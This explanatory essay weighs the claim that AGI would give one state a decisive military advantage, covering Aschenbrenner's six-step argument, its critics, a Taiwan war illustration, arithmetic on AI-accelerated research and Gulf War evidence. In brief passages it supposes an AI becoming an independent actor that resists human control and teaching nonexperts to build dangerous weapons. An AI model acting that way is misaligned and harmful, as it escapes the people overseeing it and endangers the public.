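# The argument that artificial general intelligence will be the decisive military technology

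## The claim, its terms and its main texts

Since 2023 a number of technology executives, AI researchers and government advisers have argued that the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work, will be able to dominate its rivals militarily. Several of them compare the technology to the atomic bomb. They nearly always have in mind the United States and China, which are peer rivals, meaning that they have comparable economic and military power and both have nuclear weapons. The argument is already used to support policies ranging from export controls on computer chips to a state-funded crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

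Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who now runs an investment firm focused on AGI, has made the strongest version of the claim. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he writes about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field, and says that "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He thinks a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technical edge over Iraq in the Gulf War. He also thinks it would probably be enough for the leading state to destroy a rival great power's nuclear forces before the rival could use them, with few casualties of its own.

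### The chain of links

To reach that conclusion Aschenbrenner needs six things to be true.

1. AI speeds up research. He imagines billions of automated scientists and engineers who get through a century of military progress in less than a decade.
2. The research yields new weapons. His examples include superhuman hacking, swarms of autonomous drones, near-perfect missile defence and weapons of mass destruction a thousand times more destructive than today's.
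3. The state builds the weapons in quantity and its armed forces adopt them. Robot factories would turn out millions of interceptors and billions of drones, while the wider economy grew by tens of per cent a year.
4. Rivals cannot copy or counter the weapons in time. He expects this only if American laboratories tighten their security, since China could otherwise steal the algorithms, or the trained model itself, and outbuild the United States in electricity supply.
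5. Nuclear retaliation fails to deter. Better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones would sabotage them, and interceptors would stop whatever missiles remained.
6. The state stays in control of what it has built. He regards this as an open technical problem, and allows that the leader might have to stop for six months at the critical moment to work on it.

The argument needs all six steps to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. If, for illustration, each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all six would hold about 26 per cent of the time. The steps also depend on the same AI's abilities, since an AI able to invent a new sensor may well be good at designing the factory that makes it. This is a reason to set some of the conditional chances high.

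Aschenbrenner also suggests that the first superintelligent systems might be decisive by themselves, before anyone had deployed them widely, if they could shut down an enemy's forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with a limited number of drones, or design a biological weapon. This would remove the need for most of the production and much of the slow adoption. But the argument would then depend almost entirely on a single wonder weapon, a new capability that decides a war or a rivalry by itself, and on the rival being unable to counter it.

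### AGI, superintelligence and the step between them

Writers on the subject differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre, a vice president at the research organisation RAND, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI would have "human-level or superhuman-level intelligence across a wide variety of cognitive tasks". According to the news site MeriTalk (2024), the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes AGI as systems that are as good as or better than people in all cognitive domains and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". That definition starts at parity with people, but its second half is already close to superintelligence.

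Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls the term AGI imprecise in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and prefers "powerful AI", which he sums up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". A summary of his later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes a system that is smarter than top humans in most domains, acts autonomously over long periods, uses digital tools, coordinates many copies of itself and works much faster than people do. That is well above the usual standard for AGI, and his military argument depends as much on the number and speed of the copies as on the intelligence of each one.

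Other authors switch from AGI to superintelligence without saying so. Aschenbrenner argues for the military power of superintelligence, then concludes that AGI is an existential challenge to American security. In a note on arms control, he supposes that a few months' lead "on AGI" might be decisive. Ben Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026) treats the two terms as synonyms.

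Sliding from AGI to superintelligence obscures a step in the argument. The argument assumes that a state with AGI would reach superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI systems doing AI research. Without one, AGI gives a state a very large number of competent engineers. That could still be a serious military asset. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent. But it falls short of a gap of decades in every kind of weapon, and evidence that AGI is near is not by itself evidence that such a gap is coming. In 2024 Amodei himself expected AI to help build better AI, but with a smaller effect than many people imagine, because experiments, hardware and other physical limits would hold progress back however intelligent the machines became.

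The last term is the lead, the time by which one state's AI capability is ahead of another's. The gap in capability is roughly the length of the lead multiplied by the rate of progress during it, so the same lead matters more when progress is faster. Aschenbrenner can therefore say that a year or more would be needed in one case but that mere months might be enough in another, because in a fast intelligence explosion a few months could separate human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. Whether a lead in AI becomes a lead in fielded weapons depends on production and adoption.

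Current estimates of the American lead in AI are smaller than the leads in these arguments. In *2028* (2026), Anthropic estimates that US systems are at least several months ahead of China's and thinks tighter policy might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), its chief executive, Amodei, used a longer lead, three years, to illustrate military dominance, comparing it to an army of Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

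Amodei wrote in June 2026 that AI models had gone in four years from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic put its own share above 80 per cent in *When AI Builds Itself*, published the same month. In September it estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company used its own models to produce these last two figures, so they deserve some caution. The change is easier for outsiders to see in cybersecurity. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into an attack without human help, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. These results bear mostly on the first link, though the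 ability to carry out cyberattacks also bears on the second. In June Amodei wrote that his "country of geniuses" was still a year or two away, if existing trends continued.

### The main texts

The argument took shape over about three years, in newspapers, online essays and official reports.

- July 2023: Alexander Karp, chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, wrote *Our Oppenheimer Moment* for readers of the *New York Times*. He compared the present to 1939, when Einstein urged Roosevelt to look into an atomic weapon, and concluded that the United States must press on with military AI because its adversaries will. His subject is AI weapons in general, and AGI comes up only in a phrase he borrows from other researchers.
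- June 2024: Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* online, with the AI industry and the US government as his intended readers. He concluded that an American-led alliance must reach superintelligence first and hold a lead of about two years.
- October 2024: Amodei wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* for a general audience, mostly about medicine and prosperity. One passage proposes that a coalition of democracies use AI to gain military superiority, which he calls "the stick", and offer other countries a share of the benefits as the carrot.
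- November 2024: The US-China Commission reported to Congress, and its first recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. Axios (2025), which interviewed two of the commissioners, described a broad appetite in both parties to outcompete China.
- February 2025: Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd set out five problems that AGI poses for national security officials. Mitre presented them to the Senate subcommittee in March.
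- March 2025: Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, addressed policymakers in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They took the military stakes to be enormous and concluded that rivals would sabotage any state's attempt to monopolise the technology, which makes a dash for it dangerous.
- January 2026: Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he aimed at policymakers and his own industry. Fortune (2026) reported his judgement that powerful AI may be the most serious national security threat in a century.
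- February 2026: Zweibelson told a military readership that AGI would be a weapon exceeding even the nuclear precedent, and that a state could win the race to build it and still face existential danger.
- May 2026: Anthropic addressed *2028* to American policymakers. It concluded that democracies should secure a commanding lead by that year, chiefly by keeping advanced chips and the outputs of American models away from Chinese laboratories.
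- June 2026: Amodei returned to the subject in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a programme for legislators. He expects AI to become "the dominant source of military and economic power for any nation", and asks democracies to share the supply chain among themselves and deny it to adversaries.

Several of these authors would gain if readers believed them. Karp openly declares Palantir's stake. Axios cautioned in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* that an AI investor is not a disinterested party, and added that most experts at the time did not expect AGI to grow out of existing language models. None of this refutes the argument, but it is a reason to ask for evidence for each step.

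### Asserting the claim and planning for it

Only some of the writers on this list make the full claim. Aschenbrenner, who does, concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down, but he finds it "clear" that older militaries would be hopelessly outclassed within years. Amodei comes close, saying that military dominance could follow if the country of geniuses arrives. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, is more guarded. It expects frontier AI to shape the military balance and says a state could field a new capability "in weeks, not years", but it also warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, and that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by adopting them faster.

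Mitre, by contrast, calls AGI plausible and its timing uncertain, and asks the government to plan for it because the consequences would be so large. The decisive weapon is one of five problems he describes. AGI might suddenly produce a wonder weapon, such as a first cyber strike so thorough that the victim could not strike back in kind. It might cause a systemic shift in military power as many states adopt it, for example by changing the balance between hiding and finding or between precision and mass. It might act as a "malicious mentor" that teaches nonexperts to make dangerous weapons. It might become an independent actor that resists human control. Finally, the pursuit of AGI might cause instability, because states could act on what they believe a rival is about to achieve, whether or not they are right.

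Three of these problems count against the strong claim. Under systemic shifts, Mitre cites the history of military innovation for the view that adopting a technology matters more than being first to invent it. Empowered nonexperts would spread destructive power, whereas under the strong claim one state concentrates it. An AI that escapes control would break the last link. Given this range of possibilities, Mitre told the government to learn what the technology can do, to experiment with it in search of military uses, including possible paths to a wonder weapon, and to prepare for contingencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese lead.

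### The main critics

Critics mostly attack one step in the argument. The most detailed attack is on adoption, by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* (2026), he answers the claim about fielding "in weeks" with his research on more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies, which took decades to spread through economies and armed forces. He also mocks the timetable, saying that AGI has been predicted to be two years away for as long as he has worked on the subject. His case is strongest against the assumption that fast invention means fast use. It is weaker on the intelligence explosion, because he grants that self-improving AI might spread differently, and his main evidence that it would not is the experience of one small software team at OpenAI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists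 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect adoption to take decades.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang dispute the assumption that rivals will respond too late. They argue that a state that fears permanent inferiority need not match the leader's AI if it can disable the leader's data centres first. Aschenbrenner also foresees that rivals will be tempted to do this, but hopes that a large enough lead would persuade China to accept a deal instead.

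In *The AGI Entente Delusion* (2024), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark disputes the last step of the argument. He contends that the coalition strategy is against American security interests whatever one thinks of China, because no government yet knows how to control the system it would be racing to build. The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence behind the Commission's recommendation "threadbare". This objection applies to the whole argument, since the Commission had asked for a militarised race without first showing that the prize was real.

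## What "decisive military advantage" would mean

A state has a decisive military advantage over a major rival when its superiority would let it defeat or coerce that rival with losses it would accept. This definition doesn't specify what counts as defeat or which losses are acceptable, and writers on AGI differ widely on both. Some mean a lopsided battlefield victory, and others mean permanent rule over every other state. Evidence that AI could deliver a battlefield victory is only weak evidence that it could deliver permanent rule.

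### A scale of outcomes

The phrase covers at least five outcomes, which run roughly from easiest to hardest.

1. Winning a limited war cheaply. The leader defeats the rival's forces in one place, over one dispute, and loses few people and little equipment.
2. Defeating all of the rival's conventional forces. Its army, navy and air force can no longer resist anywhere, even at home, but it keeps its nuclear weapons.
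3. Removing its nuclear retaliation. The leader can destroy, disable or intercept so many of the rival's nuclear weapons that it would accept the damage from the rest.
4. Coercing it without war. The rival gives way on something vital because it expects to lose if it refuses.
5. Keeping the position for good. The rival can never rebuild, catch up or find allies strong enough to reverse the result.

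Coercion is easier than fighting when the stakes are small. Sam Winter-Levy, who writes on AI and nuclear deterrence, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that deterrence "definitely doesn't end the possibility of coercion". Coercion is harder when vital interests are at stake, because the leading state must convince its rival in advance that resistance is hopeless. Govind Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* distinguishes capabilities that a state can reveal and still use, such as nuclear weapons, from those that work only while they stay secret. For instance, exploiting a hidden flaw in a rival's launch computers might win a war, but a government that threatened to do so would give the rival a chance to repair it.

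### Bostrom's definition and the military one

The best-known definition is at the far end of this scale. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Its holder could create what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single top decision-maker that can stop any threat to its supremacy. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the advantage more specifically as having an effective countermeasure to every possible move by one's opponents.

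A decisive military advantage is narrower than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. It belongs to a state, whereas Bostrom's could belong to a private project or to an AI. It is an advantage over one rival and only has to last as long as the war or crisis. It also relies on military means, while Bostrom's "other advantages" could include a much larger economy or, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests, an AI so persuasive that its owner wouldn't need force. So a state might be able to defeat China and still be far from world domination. In principle, it might also reach world domination without a war. Pimpale's example is an enforceable treaty that creates a joint international AI project and punishes countries that defect, which would give Bostrom's kind of advantage to the governments running the project.

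Even careful authors can confuse the two ideas. Pimpale first defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability, and the plausible political will, to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop one's own. In a later article in the same series, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he says that a state would have the advantage if it could disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at once without suffering unacceptable damage. But to meet his first definition, that state would still have to find its rivals' laboratories and keep them closed.

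### Where the authors stand

Aschenbrenner claims nearly every outcome on the scale. In *Situational Awareness*, he says a leader could obliterate a rival's forces, including nuclear ones, "without taking significant casualties", which covers the first three outcomes. He also wants the United States to use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, which is coercion, and warns that a state only months behind might never catch up. His comparison with the 1991 Gulf War supports much less. By his figures, 292 coalition soldiers and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis died. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition stopped after freeing Kuwait, leaving Saddam Hussein in power for another 12 years. The war is good evidence that a technical gap of 20 to 30 years can bring a conventional victory with few losses, but not that it can bring any of the harder outcomes.

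Amodei is harder to place. His phrase "robust military superiority" could describe any outcome from a limited victory with few losses upwards. He wants this superiority partly so that autocracies cannot conquer or sabotage democracies, which requires only a strong defence. Yet he also hopes that democracies can turn it into a "durable advantage", which is close to keeping it permanently.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation. It adds that the leap in capability must be sudden, since a rival could match or disrupt a gradual one. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still held, from a "strategic monopoly", which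 would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at that state's mercy.

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) treats a military advantage as decisive if a state could strike first without suffering retaliation. The paper calls this "nuclear primacy" and suggests that a large lead in AI might make it affordable. A state with nuclear primacy could credibly threaten to win almost any war, so it would gain leverage even if it never fired a weapon.

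The political scientist James Fearon instead asks whether AGI would help a state take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed one. He argues that it would not in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and colleagues. But he accepts that AI could help a state seize "marginal territory", much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. So he and Aschenbrenner disagree much less about limited wars than about the survival of great powers.

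A state could pass Pimpale's test and fail Fearon's. For example, it might destroy every missile in China but lack the troops to hold even one Chinese province. Pimpale expects a disarmed country to surrender anyway, because the attacker could still threaten it with nuclear weapons. Whether disarmament would lead to surrender is one of the main points of disagreement.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the most demanding definition, under which a state can indefinitely secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power". They doubt this is possible but think other governments may fear it anyway.

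### An illustration: a war over Taiwan

Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that China tries to invade Taiwan and the United States, which has a two-year lead in AI and has already turned it into weapons, decides to fight.

With enough of an edge to win a limited war with few losses, the United States could use drones, mines and missiles to sink the invasion fleet in the strait. Taiwan would remain outside Beijing's control for the time being. But the United States could not stop China from firing missiles at the island from the mainland, or from building another fleet. The war would also stay limited only if both governments wanted it to. The defender probably has the easier task in such a war. Fearon expects better surveillance and targeting to hurt attackers most, because they have to cross open ground. He thinks that if China had the lead instead, AI-aided targeting might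 help it disable American forces in the Western Pacific early in an attack.

If the United States could defeat all of China's conventional forces, it could destroy China's ships in port, its aircraft on their runways, and its missile launchers on the mainland. China could then neither invade Taiwan nor blockade it. The United States still could not march on Beijing or choose China's government, because Chinese leaders facing overthrow would have nuclear weapons and little reason not to use them. The air campaign would carry some of the same danger, since China could mistake strikes on missile bases for the start of an attack on its nuclear force.

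If the United States could also prevent China from retaliating with nuclear weapons, it could bomb the mainland or threaten the government itself without expecting to lose American cities. But if China had 600 warheads and the attack and missile defences together stopped 99 per cent of them, six would still get through. An American president might accept that risk to save the United States, but would be much less likely to accept it for Taiwan. Even a perfect strike would not give the United States the means to govern China's 1.4 billion people.

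The United States might not have to fight if it could show China convincingly that these weapons worked. China might then call off the invasion and accept limits on its landing craft. The threat would fail if Chinese leaders thought Washington was bluffing, or if they expected to lose power at home by backing down. Even if it worked over Taiwan, it might not work for other demands, because a government that gave up an invasion might still fight to keep its political system.

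To settle the matter for good, the United States would have to stop China from ever rebuilding its forces or developing comparable AI. That would probably require decades of inspections in Chinese data centres, chip factories and laboratories, backed by the threat of force, and similar controls on any country that might help China. Later American presidents would have to continue the policy. The United States would then be trying to run much of the world, which is roughly what Bostrom's definition describes, and could no longer claim to be only defending Taiwan.

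### Why superiority need not bring political control

Political results depend on each side's strength and on how much it cares about the dispute. Fearon compares an intense conflict between major powers without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. Nuclear weapons turn it into an auction, in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear escalation or by accepting limited nuclear damage. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still outbid a stronger one if it cares more. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its leaders have kept developing nuclear weapons despite American superiority.

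This argument works only while the weaker side has something to bid. Aschenbrenner and Pimpale can reply that a state that has lost its nuclear forces has nothing left to bid. But Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would settle everyday disputes, because nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons. He also points out that the United States did not lack military capacity in Afghanistan or Iraq but still could not impose the form of government it wanted. He thinks AGI might make occupation even harder, because people who suspect that every message is enemy propaganda may resist more stubbornly.

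Afghanistan and Iraq are weaker evidence about the most extreme scenarios. The human soldiers who occupied those countries were expensive to keep in place, and their deaths reduced support at home. Aschenbrenner imagines dictators who control their own populations with millions of robot police and near-total surveillance. A conqueror with the same machines could stay much longer than the Americans did. However, robot policing is one more technology that would have to work at enormous scale, and the conqueror would have to be willing to use it.

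Bostrom separates having an advantage from being willing to use it. Pimpale thinks willingness should count, since a method a government would never use is hardly an advantage to it. He gives the example of a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity. A terrorist group might find this acceptable and a democracy would not, so whether a weapon is decisive can depend on who holds it. Actors can also show restraint when the temptation is strong, as the United States did when it alone had the atomic bomb and did not try to conquer the world.

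Allies limit the leading country too. In the Taiwan case, American forces would rely heavily on bases in Japan, and the Japanese government would have to consider the risk that a cornered China might still strike Tokyo. If the United States began to look capable of dominating everyone, some countries might prefer to help China recover.

### When rivals only believe in the advantage

Mitre's warning that states may act on mistaken beliefs about a rival's progress applies even if no decisive advantage is possible. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher who contributed to the same collection as Fearon, goes further, arguing that what leaders believe about AGI matters more for stability than how fast it arrives or what it can do. Those beliefs could easily be wrong. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that AI is much harder to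 count than aircraft or missiles, and that current assessments of its abilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore go to war, each expecting to win.

They also warn that fear of a disarming first strike, even if unjustified, could make a state quick to fire in a crisis. Pimpale expects governments that doubt their deterrents to expand their arsenals and rely more on launching as soon as their sensors indicate an attack. In the Taiwan case, Chinese leaders who thought their deterrent would stop working in two years might invade while it still worked, or attack American data centres to prevent that. They could do either even if the American programme was going to fail.

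How dangerous the fear becomes depends on several beliefs. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary might doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the adversary's survival. Each doubt weakens the case for a desperate response, as does the expectation that any advantage will be temporary. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might even be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then put it to better use themselves. He adds that they might doubt the US government's ability to control a system built by a private laboratory. But Patell and Guest cite some evidence against relying on that doubt. Research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at Go, found that Chinese military analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

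Weisiger concludes that the pursuit of military AI will be destabilising only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about its immediate effects. Some of those claims come from the people building the technology. In a 2024 essay, Amodei linked military superiority to an "eternal 1991", referring to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Katzke and Futerman argue that such statements give China and Russia a clear reason to fear for their security.

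## How faster research could open a military technology gap

Rivals would be right to fear a sudden gap in weapons only if AI could open one. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expects faster research to do this. An intelligence explosion would produce billions of automated scientists, who would then make a century of military progress in less than ten years.

He illustrates the pace by imagining the military advances of the twentieth century sped up. An army that started with "horses and rifles and trenches" would have modern tanks within a couple of years. Supersonic fighters, nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles would follow a couple of years later, and stealth aircraft and precision weapons a couple of years after that. A rival three years behind would at best have its first tanks when the leader already had intercontinental missiles.

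A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so each year of lead would be worth about ten years of weapons development. A lead of two or three years would roughly match the 20 to 30 years that Aschenbrenner gives for the coalition's edge over Iraq in 1991. A one-year lead, the bottom of his range, would do so only if research ran at 20 or 30 times the normal pace. The rival would also keep advancing, narrowing the gap by a year for each year of the lead. A three-month lead would yield only two and a half years of extra progress, so his suggestion that months might be decisive depends on hacking or similar means rather than a new generation of weapons.

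Amodei's comparison of Second World War Marines with medieval swordsmen implies a far larger gap. Roughly 500 years separate the two, so a side with a three-year lead would have to make progress at more than 150 times the normal rate to open such a gap. Weapons changed slowly for much of that period, though, and Amodei probably meant only that one side would be unable to hurt the other. He doesn't calculate the gap, but he does say that of 100 million "geniuses" in a data centre, 10 million could work on weapons research, another 10 million on drone manufacture and another 10 million on military strategy. How much sooner a new weapon would arrive depends on what the 10 million weapons researchers would have to wait for.

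### How much AI speeds up AI research

The evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes mostly from programming. Anthropic's figures for Claude's share of its code and research don't measure how much sooner the next model arrives. Amodei calls the data in *When AI Builds Itself* initial and internal, and says it bears on the possibility that models will one day build better models on their own.

A laboratory could have AI write nearly all its code and still speed up its research only modestly. Suppose that programming takes 40 per cent of a research team's time and AI makes it ten times faster, while choosing what to try, waiting for experiments to run and working out what the results mean take as long as before. The team would work about 1.6 times faster. Even if programming took no time, the pace would double only if programming had previously taken up half the team's time.

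The same arithmetic suggests that slow gains now are weak evidence against fast gains later. If AI made 90 per cent of the work ten times faster, the work as a whole would go about 5.3 times faster; at 99 per cent, about 9.2 times. Most of the benefit comes when AI takes over the last few tasks. Miles Brundage, a contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, forecasts that AI will be capable of most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. If he is right, AI will soon be able to speed up much more of research than coding.

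Computing power may then become the main constraint. Aschenbrenner estimates that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress, and much of the rest comes from using more chips. These contributions add together, so if each accounted for half, and automated researchers improved algorithms ten times faster while the supply of chips grew at its usual rate, AI would progress 5.5 times faster overall. However, researchers test new algorithms on the same scarce chips, so algorithms may not improve that quickly unless the automated researchers also find ways to learn more from each experiment.

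Outsiders may eventually have better evidence than a company's account of its own work. Amodei wants the law to require independent testing of the most powerful models for four kinds of risk, including automated research that could make the other three worse.

### From faster thinking to faster weapons

Weapons take longer to test than software does. Suppose that 40 per cent of the time needed to develop a weapon is spent on thinking, which AI makes ten times faster, and 60 per cent on building and testing, which it makes twice as fast. A ten-year project would then take 3.4 years, with 0.4 years of thinking and three years of building and testing. The whole project would be only about 2.9 times faster, even though the thinking was ten times faster.

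In general, if thinking takes a share *t* of a project's time and goes *a* times faster, while building and testing go *b* times faster, the whole project goes 1 ÷ (*t*/*a* + (1 − *t*)/*b*) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The shares here are illustrative, and real shares would differ greatly between a hacking tool and a submarine. The table shows what happens when they vary.

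| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking goes faster by | Building and testing go faster by | Whole project goes faster by | Years of normal progress in three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10 times | 2 times | 2.9 times | 9 |
| 20% | 10 times | 2 times | 2.4 times | 7 |
| 80% | 10 times | 2 times | 5.6 times | 17 |
| 40% | 1,000 times | 2 times | 3.3 times | 10 |
| 40% | 10 times | no change | 1.6 times | 5 |
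| 40% | 10 times | 5 times | 6.3 times | 19 |
| 40% | 100 times | 10 times | 15.6 times | 47 |

With the original shares, a state with a three-year lead would make about nine years of normal progress while its rival made three, putting it about six years ahead. It would need a lead of about ten years to open a 20-year gap. Making the thinking a thousand times faster hardly helps, because the project still has to wait for the prototypes. For the whole project to go ten times faster, building and testing would have to go at least six times faster, even if the thinking took no time at all. The compressed century therefore depends heavily on physical work, which Aschenbrenner assumes robots will also speed up.

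In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon expects a delay between idea and use in almost every case, because engineering, production and training come in between. Amodei describes a similar bottleneck in medicine. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process, and he warns that AI will jam the system with more candidates unless regulators change their methods. He proposes replacing some of the slow experiments with simulations. Weapons designers could do the same wherever they understand the physics well enough to trust a simulation. Armed forces can also accept risks that a drug regulator can't, particularly in wartime, although weapons that skip testing may turn out to have faults in battle.

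The calculation could be too pessimistic because it covers a single project, and a state with millions of additional engineers could run many more projects at once. Each weapon would still take about a third of the usual time, but the state would develop a much wider range of them. It could also move fastest on weapons that require little physical construction. A weapon made entirely of software can be tested on a computer, so the gap would probably open in cyberattack well before submarines or missile defence.

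### Checking the Gulf War figures

Aschenbrenner's figure of 292 coalition dead is fairly close to the 240 that the defence analyst Stephen Biddle gives in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), and the two counts probably include different kinds of death.

The number of Iraqi dead is much less certain. Aschenbrenner's range of 20,000 to 50,000 includes the estimate of 30,000 to 40,000 that the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported just after the war. Later work points to the bottom of the range. A survey of the air war commissioned by the US Air Force estimated 10,000 to 12,000 combat deaths in the air campaign and up to 10,000 casualties on the ground, according to Frontline's *iraqi death toll*. *The Wages of War* gives a similar figure for the ground fighting, 8,000 to 10,500 killed. The Independent reported a much lower estimate from John Heidenrich, a former US defence intelligence analyst, who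 thought as few as 1,500 Iraqi soldiers may have died. The war was extraordinarily one-sided on any of these figures.

Aschenbrenner's account of how the coalition won is more misleading. He says the coalition barely matched the Iraqis in numbers, or had fewer troops and tanks. Biddle finds that its 795,000 troops clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole, although some important battles were fairly even. Aschenbrenner also describes a 100-hour ground war without mentioning the six weeks of bombing before it, which by Biddle's figures destroyed about 48 per cent of Iraq's tanks in the theatre. So a large part of the 3,000 Iraqi tank losses that Aschenbrenner compares with the coalition's 31 must have happened before the ground attack began.

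### Biddle's explanation of the war

Biddle set out to explain why the coalition lost so few people. Fewer than one in every 3,000 of its soldiers died, which was less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967 and about a thousandth of the rate for the US Marines who landed at Tarawa in 1943. Even the best published forecast of casualties was too high by a factor of three, and most were too high by more than a factor of ten.

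He argues that better weapons alone can't explain this. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and many of their crews fought back. The two US Marine divisions mainly used tanks from the 1960s, without the thermal sights or advanced armour of the US Army's M1A1, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. In exercises in the Mojave Desert, American units with M1A1s nearly always lost to a highly skilled opposing force that simulated the Soviet-designed T-72s used by Iraq's best troops. But skill alone can't explain it either, since earlier armies with a comparable advantage in skill suffered far heavier losses.

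Biddle argues that each made the other more effective, because new technology made mistakes much more damaging. His main example is a tank battle on 26 February 1991, known as 73 Easting after a line on the map. Three American cavalry troops, each with 20 to 30 armoured vehicles, attacked a brigade of Iraq's elite Republican Guard in a sandstorm. They destroyed 113 armoured vehicles and lost one to Iraqi fire.

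The Iraqis had piled loose sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles couldn't stop a modern shell, and they showed the Americans where to aim. The Iraqi outposts also failed to warn the main force. After weeks of air attack, many crews had got used to leaving their tanks for shelter whenever they heard explosions, so American ground troops reached empty tanks.

The Institute for Defense Analyses and the US Army had built a detailed computer simulation of the battle, which Biddle used to compare the outcome with and without particular mistakes and technologies.

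| Simulated conditions | US vehicles lost |
|---|---|
| The battle as it happened, with both Iraqi mistakes | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive a warning but don't dig in properly | about 2 |
| Iraqis make neither mistake | almost 50 |
| Both mistakes, but Americans have no thermal sights | 16 |
| Both mistakes, but Americans have neither thermal sights nor control of the air | 40 |
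| Both mistakes, but American attackers arrive strung out | more than 25 |

In that version, the Americans lost almost 50 vehicles, over 70 per cent of their force, while the Iraqis lost only about 30. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (1997), in which Biddle answered his critics, explains that the simulation gave the Iraqis American levels of skill in everything except the two mistakes. Removing both mistakes therefore made the forces equally skilled, and the result shows what might happen if such forces fought with unequal weapons. One simulated desert battle can't show how a whole war between skilled opponents would go, but it does suggest that a technical lead like the coalition's would help much less against a competent army than it did against Iraq's.

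Other historians of the war disagree about how much technology mattered. John Mueller, in *The Perfect Enemy*, thinks the war chiefly showed how easy it is to run over an enemy with poor leadership, planning and morale. Daryl Press originally argued that either the coalition's technology or its skill would have been enough on its own. As evidence for technology, he cited a battle at Wadi al-Batin, where he thought the American tanks were nearly invulnerable. Biddle replied that the Iraqis there were poor shots, scoring between four and eleven hits from at least 76 tanks, and that they still knocked out four American tanks from the side or rear. Press later concluded, in *The Myth of Air Power in the Persian Gulf War* (2001), that the bombing was "neither sufficient nor necessary" for victory, and gave more weight to the training and equipment of the ground troops.

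Biddle also replied that Press had answered an easier question. Press had explained a lopsided victory, which Israel had already achieved in 1967, while Biddle wanted to explain unprecedentedly low losses. For the argument about AGI, though, Press's question may be more relevant, since many governments would accept losses like Israel's in 1967. If technology alone could have produced such a victory, Aschenbrenner's comparison is better than Biddle's account suggests.

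Biddle's results also support Aschenbrenner's argument. In the simulation, correcting only one of the two mistakes hardly helped the Iraqis. An army facing much better technology has to be nearly perfect, and few armies are. The side with better AI might have more skill as well as better weapons, since it could copy the same expert software into every drone. However, the Iraqis could have avoided both mistakes with spades and a one-word radio message, and a rival's AI might be good enough to identify such simple fixes even if it were three years behind.

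### Limits on what intelligence can do

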